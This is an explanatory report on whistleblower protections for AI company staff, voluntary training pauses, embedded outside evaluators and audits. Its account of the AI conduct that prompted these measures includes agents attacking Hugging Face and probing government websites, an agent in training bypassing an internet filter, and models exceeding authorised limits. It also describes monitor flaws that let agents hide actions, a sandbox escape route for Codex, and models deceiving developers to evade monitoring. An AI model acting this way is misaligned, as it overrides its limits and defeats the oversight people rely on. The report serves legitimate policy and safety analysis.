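The letter went further than the evidence when it described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had dismissed for sharing information with an outside safety group. That reason fits what Korbak and Balesni say they heard, but Wang says OpenAI gave her a different one. The word "whistleblower" is also questionable, since the three say they were doing authorised work and disclosed no secrets.

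OpenAI did not have to answer the questions, because the signatories were in the House minority and could not issue a subpoena. Common Dreams reports that Casar and 18 other Democrats had separately asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to call the chief executives of the largest AI companies to testify under oath. There is no sign that OpenAI has published an answer to the October letter, or that any of the three researchers has sued. California's November lawsuit concerns OpenAI's testing and its public claims about safeguards.

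## Whistleblower law for AI company staff

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were worried about AI models that nobody can monitor. Building such a model breaks no American law, and American law mostly protects people who report something illegal. Since January 2026, a California law called SB 53 has also protected some AI staff who report dangers that break no law, and a bill in Congress would protect many more. Neither clearly covers talking to outside safety researchers, which Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni say OpenAI held against them.

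### The parts of a whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws differ mainly in how they answer six questions:

1. Whom does the law protect? It may cover only employees, or also contractors, former staff and job applicants.
2. What may they report? Most laws list violations of particular rules, and some add dangers to the public.
3. What must they believe? A reasonable belief is usually enough, so an employee can turn out to be wrong if a colleague with the same facts could have reached the same conclusion.
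4. To whom may they report? The usual choices are a manager, a regulator or a legislator, and only rarely a journalist.
5. Who has to prove what?
6. What does a winner get? It may be the old job, lost pay, damages or a share of a fine.

An employee who fails any of the first four tests has no claim, however badly her employer treated her.

The burden of proof matters most when an employer gives another reason for a dismissal. Under many newer laws, the employee has to show that her report was a contributing factor, which can be one reason among several. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule is the main legal response to Margaret Mitchell's complaint that a company can always find another reason, because it puts the heavier burden on the employer, which holds the records.

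### What older American law leaves out

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud against the shareholders of listed companies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added protection and rewards for people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that laws like these did not help the signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter, who feared dangers that were still legal.

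Narrow definitions have excluded whistleblowers even under securities law. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

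The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken a law. Federal law does not give the same protection to an engineer at an AI company who reports a dangerous model. New York State's general whistleblower law extends similar protection to private employees.

### California's SB 53

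California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest developers do. Most of the law concerns published safety frameworks and incident reports, but it also added a short chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code.

The chapter covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Korbak probably qualified because his job at OpenAI was monitoring models, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably did not. The definition of a covered employee doesn't mention contractors or former staff.

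A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
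- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition covers dangers that no other law prohibits, but the threshold is high. Ryan Beiermeister's objections to ChatGPT's "adult mode" concerned harm to teenagers and other individual users, not a single disaster on this scale, so SB 53 would probably not have protected her. Employees may also report violations of the law's transparency rules, such as a company publishing a false statement about catastrophic risk.

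To be protected, the employee needs reasonable cause for her belief and must report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list. A company may not retaliate against her for such a report, or use a contract to prevent it.

Companies with annual revenue above $500m must also give covered staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must give each person who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation, and show reports at least quarterly to all officers and directors except those the report accuses. If companies follow this rule, directors will have a source of information besides the chief executive, which OpenAI's board needed in 2023.

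SB 53 uses the two-part burden of proof. A court can order temporary relief while a case continues, and can make the company pay a winning employee's legal fees. The law does not offer rewards or double back pay.

The public can't yet tell how often staff have used these protections, because the attorney general's yearly summaries of their reports begin in 2027. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 relied on other laws.

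### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S.1792, in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House version is H.R.3460. The Senate bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, not just AI developers. A hospital technician who reported a dangerous diagnostic system could qualify, as could Coxon.

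The bill covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. The second is either a breach of federal law related to AI or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The clause about danger would extend protection to reports of lawful conduct.

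Leopold Aschenbrenner says he warned OpenAI's directors that foreign spies could steal its secrets, a risk that closely fits the bill's definition of a security vulnerability. If the bill had been law when OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, he would have had to show that the warning contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for sending a document to three outside researchers. The bill would not have protected him for sending the document.

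The bill would let employees report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or a colleague they reasonably believed could investigate or stop the problem. No contract could waive these rights, and no employer could insist on private arbitration before an employee sought help from the government or a court. The bill would protect what someone told a Senate committee but not a book, so it would have been of limited help to Sarah Wynn-Williams, whom Meta took to arbitration over her memoir.

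An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included legal costs.

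Under the bill, an employee must complain to the Labor Department before suing. These complaints follow the procedures in a whistleblower law for airline workers, which sets a 90-day filing deadline. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as allowing six years for a claim, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. An employee who relied on it could miss the deadline for the complaint and lose her claim.

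### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to strengthen it. They wrote their analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps AI company insiders raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. Both groups favour broad protection, so the paper is advocacy rather than a neutral review.

They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which no earlier federal whistleblower law contains. They argue that an employee would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and that the company could cite any response, however superficial, in its defence. The first argument is somewhat overstated, because the bill also protects someone who reasonably but wrongly believes that a violation has occurred. But the wording does create a problem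 for early warnings, because the first person to notice a danger may report it before the company has had a chance to respond, when there is no failure yet. Deleting the phrase, as they propose, would protect that report too.

The amendment would also cover people at outside evaluation organisations. Evaluators may learn that a company has reported its test results selectively, but they work for a separate organisation, often without any payment from the company. The amendment would protect anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

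Another proposed amendment would expressly count equity that an employee has not yet earned when a court calculates a whistleblower's award. Courts have not settled how to treat such equity, so a potential whistleblower can't know how much to expect. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay for Anthropic engineers of about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An engineer who lost a year's pay would get about $1.1m if a court doubled the whole amount, but between roughly $480,000 and $620,000 if it left out equity.

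The other amendments would:

- protect reports about violations of state AI laws, made to state officials as well as federal ones
- protect people who help a colleague make a report, or refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal
- presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proves otherwise
- ban contracts that discourage reports, and not merely make them unenforceable
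- treat the withdrawal of a work visa as retaliation, and let the employee stay in the country while the case continues
- allow fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation, and prison for managers who knowingly retaliate
- protect public disclosure if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent

The ban on contracts that discourage reporting would probably help the most people. The existing text lets an employee who has signed a broad secrecy agreement ignore it when she reports to Congress, but this helps her only if she knows about it. The protection for public disclosure would depart furthest from American tradition, as Gitau and colleagues acknowledge.

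### The failed attempt to pass the bill

In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, which has jurisdiction over the bill. Senator Chuck Grassley's office quotes their argument that insiders had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Grassley chairs a different committee, so he could not schedule a committee vote on the bill.

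In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November but does not name anyone who objected or give a reason. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* describes how one senator stopped a different bill, on the energy costs of data centres, a day after it passed the House 417 to 3. The failure of Grassley's attempt therefore does not show that many senators oppose whistleblower protection.

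If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Ending Senate debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so the Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Two could come from Grassley and Josh Hawley, another of the bill's sponsors.

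President Trump could still veto the bill. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for laws on the safety of advanced models, but calls the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain under divided government. The whistleblower bill has better prospects than most because it already has sponsors from both parties and would not require a new agency.

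### Europe's directive and reporting tool

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports of violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders, and people who work for a company's suppliers. It could therefore protect some outside evaluators whom the American bill would not cover.

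A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She can report inside the company or go directly to the authorities. She can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public faces an imminent danger. If she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. Her burden is lighter than in California because she doesn't have to prove that her report was a contributing factor.

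The directive covers violations of law and acts that defeat a law's purpose, but not every danger. This gap matters less than it would in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Some dangerous conduct that would be legal in America therefore breaks the law in Europe, and staff may report it.

The European AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can submit reports in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. An engineer in San Francisco could use it to report a model that her company sells in Europe. But her main protection would be anonymity, because the directive works through each member country's own laws, and she would probably struggle to use French or German employment law to get back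 a job in California.

### New York City's proposed rewards

One of the bills the New York City Council considered at its hearing in October 2026 would give whistleblowers a share of fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties above $1m, and the city gives residents who report idling trucks a quarter of the fine. The federal AI bill contains no rewards, as Legal 500 notes, though people who report fraud against the government can sometimes earn them under the False Claims Act.

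If whistleblowers are paid a share of the fine, small fines will produce small rewards. SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1m for one violation of its transparency rules, so a whistleblower who received a quarter would get no more than $250,000. At that rate, it would take a fine of about $8m to match the nearly $2m in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. And because companies can't be fined for lawful conduct, rewards could encourage staff to report that a company had broken a safety rule, but not that the rule was too weak.

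### Whether federal law could override the states

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. This is called preemption. Supporters argue that one set of national rules would spare companies from complying with 50 different sets and help the United States compete with China. Opponents answer that Congress has not passed such rules, so blocking state laws would leave little in their place.

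In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws he considered onerous, and to consider withholding money from states that kept them. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that officials of both parties objected. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states". A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but the threat of lost funding or a federal lawsuit can still discourage a legislature.

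The White House also intervened in Utah, where a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, had proposed a bill similar to SB 53 that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state Senate. In June Fiefia and 202 other state legislators signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws.

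The main federal proposal is now the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its original text would stop states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. By November Trahan was revising it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Obernolte also sponsors the whistleblower bill in the House, so supporting a federal override of state AI laws does not necessarily mean opposing whistleblower protections.

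The original version could weaken SB 53's protections without mentioning employees. SB 53 protects people who report either a catastrophic risk or a breach of its transparency rules. If Congress cancelled those rules, the protection for reporting breaches would become useless. The protection for reporting catastrophic risks might survive, depending on how courts read the federal law. Grassley's bill contains no preemption clause, so employees could use it alongside state law.

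### Three acts and the laws that would protect them

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company in California learns that the company is testing a model's hacking abilities behind weak safeguards. The test is legal, but she reasonably believes the model could escape and cause a disaster. The table compares three things she might do. The columns for the federal bill and the EU directive assume that those laws apply to her.

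| Act | Older federal law | SB 53 | Federal bill as introduced | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses to sign a non-disparagement clause | No | Not directly, but the clause cannot block a protected report | Not directly, but the clause cannot waive her rights | Not directly, but the clause cannot waive her rights |
| She reports the test to a regulator | Only if it also involves fraud or another violation | Yes, if the danger meets the catastrophic-risk definition and she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | Probably, if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond properly | Only if the test breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose |
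| She discusses it with a private nonprofit evaluator | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who refuses to sign, because they protect people who disclose something and she has not disclosed anything yet. A company could still offer her money to stop criticising it in the press. She might have a claim in California if the clause were so broad that it blocked reports to the attorney general, because SB 53 forbids such a contract and another California law protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. The July amendment on refusing illegal orders could help her similarly under federal law.

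SB 53 and the federal bill would protect her best if she reported to a regulator. But under SB 53 she would have to explain how the test could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of damage. The attack on Hugging Face did not come close to either figure. An employee might sensibly report smaller failures because they could lead to larger ones, but would then have to hope that a court accepted the connection.

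Of the three acts, talking to an evaluator would give the researcher the least legal protection. She would be protected if she gave the same facts to the attorney general, who may employ no AI specialists. Her best argument under the federal bill would be that the evaluator was "working for the employer" and had authority to investigate. That might succeed if the company had hired the evaluator for this purpose, but it would be weaker if the evaluator were independent and unpaid. The July amendments would protect the evaluator's own staff, but they would protect the researcher only indirectly, for example if she were helping an evaluator prepare a report to Congress.

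### Objections and the drafters' answers

Companies worry that whistleblower laws will expose trade secrets. SB 53 and the federal bill limit this risk by protecting reports to officials and people inside the company, not to competitors or the press. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But that immunity may not cover a report about a danger that breaks no law. The federal bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so a company could argue that its employee had no right to share the secret. A sentence extending the 2016 immunity to AI dangers would remove this doubt.

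The bill also protects a report to any of the 535 members of Congress. The Constitution shields them from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a careless member could reveal a company's secret without legal consequence. Grassley answers that secrecy agreements do more harm. Whistleblowers Blog quotes him calling them "a violation of free speech" and "a way of covering up things that are wrong". The constitutional right to free speech restrains governments, not private employers, so the first phrase is more a political point than a legal one. The second describes OpenAI's secret exit agreements fairly well, but not every agreement that protects a model's design.

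The drafters treated whistleblowers partly as a national security safeguard, since the bill expressly protects people who report that a foreign power could steal advanced AI. The bill has no separate rules for classified information, but giving such information to someone without clearance is normally illegal, so it would not count as a "lawful act". The July amendment on public disclosure explicitly excludes classified material. SB 53 avoids a conflict with the federal government by excluding risks from its lawful activities. The catastrophic-risk provision in SB 53 would therefore not protect Google employees who object to the Pentagon's lawful use of the company's models.

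Employers also fear that someone who expects to lose her job for poor work could report a supposed danger and then call her dismissal retaliation. The reasonable-belief requirement excludes invented dangers, and the employer can still win by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway. The airline rules that the bill borrows let the Labor Department charge a person up to $1,000 for a frivolous complaint, though that would do little to deter a well-paid engineer. The EU directive requires member countries to penalise people who knowingly report false information.

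The proposed 90-day presumption would make opportunistic reports more tempting, but an example suggests that the burden on companies would be modest. Suppose a company dismisses 5% of its staff each year for good reasons, and 100 employees report dangers. If they are as likely as anyone else to deserve dismissal, about one of them (5% × 90/365, or 1.2%) would have lost the job within 90 days anyway. The company would have to justify that dismissal with evidence, which it should have if it documented the poor work. The number would be higher if people who expected dismissal rushed to file reports, so the date when a manager first recorded a problem would be important.

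## Voluntary pauses, outside evaluators and audits

Whistleblowers would matter less if company leaders reliably stopped dangerous work themselves. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some of their riskiest work, although no regulator had ordered them to. Both also promised to let outside researchers work inside the company and check how it manages risk.

### What made the companies pause

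On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

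OpenAI's new precautions did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had also suspended all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to a different incident, in which OpenAI discovered that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

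On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had admitted that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

Both companies acted after their models had entered other people's systems. The pauses show that their leaders will accept delays once a danger is obvious. They are weaker evidence that leaders will act on a warning, because two employees had warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring months before the attack, and the executives kept to the testing schedule.

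OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI gave up revenue before any customer could come to harm. But it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and legislators and state officials were investigating the company when it made the decision. We can't tell from this whether OpenAI would hold back a model if it were not under investigation, or if a rival were ahead.

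The public does not know whether OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees pressed for any of these decisions. If executives made them on their own, they can reverse them without anyone else's approval.

### Calls for the whole industry to slow down

In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking for slower development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate how fast they improve their models, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

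Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His example supports the view that companies can judge for themselves when to stop, but one company's delay does little to slow its competitors. President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and later promised never to "stifle" the technology. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among the opponents. Nvidia sells the chips AI companies use to train their models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

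A joint slowdown would remove the usual excuse for continuing, which is that somebody less careful will get there first. But each company would have to believe that the others were keeping their promises, and training happens out of sight in private data centres. Amodei therefore called outside evaluators "the key step for verifiability", in a passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

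### What METR may see at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff. An ordinary evaluator usually receives a finished model for a short time and asks it questions. This testing can reveal what the model is able to do, but not how the company trained it, what went wrong, or whether staff followed the company's safety rules.

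Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

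Evaluators still cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material, or the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about its designs because evaluators may also work with other companies. The company says it will try to share such details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. Withholding the architecture could matter a great deal, because a design change can make a model's reasoning unreadable, which is what OpenAI's dismissed researchers feared.

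Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

These terms are much better than METR's early ones. When METR tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, it had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to reveal its findings, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR said that nobody should describe the work as an audit. But in October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

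### A finding with most of the evidence removed

Before it had embedded evaluators at Anthropic, METR began studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The study lasted about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it received, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with important staff. METR had good access, but Anthropic still withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

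METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

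No outsider who read only Anthropic's public risk report could have discovered this. The finding also changes how Amodei's essay reads, because his company was speeding up while he asked the industry to slow down. It doesn't prove that he was insincere, since he wanted companies to slow down together and most of the period METR measured came before the essay.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the project's terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss.

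Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that a full account would give competitors a "roadmap for others to go faster" and increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument, since a method that doubles the speed of research would be very useful to a rival. But the cuts also suit Anthropic commercially, as McCandlish acknowledged, and outsiders who haven't seen the missing pages can't tell which reason mattered more.

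Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. METR can therefore say publicly that Anthropic seems to have crossed one of its own thresholds, but Anthropic still decides how to respond.

### OpenAI's narrower arrangements

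OpenAI tried embedding outside evaluators before either Amodei's essay or Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the software that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they used company devices that stayed in the building.

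They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to escape its security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using it. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had done so. This arrangement is worse than METR's with Anthropic, which lets readers know when something is missing so they can ask why.

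On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend about six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
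- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These are useful investigations by capable groups, but they fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised to match. The evaluators work for limited periods, cannot read the company's internal chat, and can talk only to certain staff. None is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was central to Amodei's proposal. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord, not as fulfilling Altman's pledge. It plans broader work with some of the groups in 2027.

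### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71m in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Companies do give it access to their models and free computing credits, which it uses in evaluations, research and engineering.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees, but it still needs the companies' cooperation. If Anthropic withdrew its access after a harsh report, METR could no longer do its main work there. The companies depend on METR too, because a company that shut out the best-known evaluator after a critical report would look as if it had something to hide.

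Gyges argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to act as a real check, because Anthropic can revoke any power it grants. He wrote this in September, before the agreement on publication rights, but no law requires Anthropic to keep METR in its offices. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in AI, and Musk's seat on DeepMind's ethics board was another example.

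The companies also have reason to worry about security. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May had tried to reach internal data through a part of its system it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. An organisation that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target for spies. That is a good reason to keep some material on the companies' own computers, but it doesn't justify hiding the conclusions.

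### The White House accord and the law

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its main promises are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so a company would break no law by hiring a lenient auditor or none at all.

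State legislators have tried to turn such promises into legal duties. Illinois has an audit law, which a company can't withdraw from as it could from a voluntary agreement. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, originally proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certified developers would have had an advantage in some lawsuits. Developers could also have chosen which approved organisation certified them, so the most lenient one might have attracted the most business.

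The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher. For Meta, with about $200bn of revenue in 2025, the maximum would be about $6bn. These powers apply less clearly to a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California than to one it sells in Europe.

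| Inspector | What it can see | What it can publish | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, except customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow cuts, which METR can criticise | Nothing |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff, under escort | A broad summary, with cuts they could not reveal | Nothing |
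| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and certain staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for cuts, and Apollo can explain their effect | Nothing |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Whatever the company agrees to show | Whatever the company agrees to | Nothing |
| European Commission | Documents, models and source code | Its decisions, but not trade secrets | Information, safety measures, withdrawal from the market and fines |

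Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. Karpf's objection applies here, since no government would penalize Anthropic for shutting METR out. But METR already has people on site who know how to read training records, and the Commission's legal powers will achieve little unless it can hire or appoint people with the same skills.

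### Why auditors fail when the client chooses them

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52m from the energy company Enron, $25m of it for auditing and the rest for other services. It approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. An auditor that challenges a client risks losing its fees at once, whereas the damage from a missed fraud may come years later, if at all, and fall mostly on other people. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a public body to inspect auditors, barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and put independent directors in charge of hiring them.

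An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, tested a more radical change. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe how they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and measured some of the pollution again to check their work. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

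AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators. Random assignment might work badly while only a few groups have the necessary expertise, but the body could at least approve a company's choice and prevent the company from dismissing an evaluator after a critical report. Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, so that readers of an auditor's statement would know how thorough the audit was. The lowest level relies on limited access for a limited time, and the highest is meant to be reliable even if the company deliberately deceives the auditor.

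These reforms assume that auditors know what to measure. A pollution auditor can compare an instrument's reading with a legal limit, but there is no accepted way to measure the risk that people will lose control of an AI system. Cotra (2026) therefore argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to concentrate on verification. She argues that the companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, so outside groups should investigate the risks and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then dispute the evaluators' conclusions, and the public could judge whether an evaluator had been thorough or too lenient with the company.

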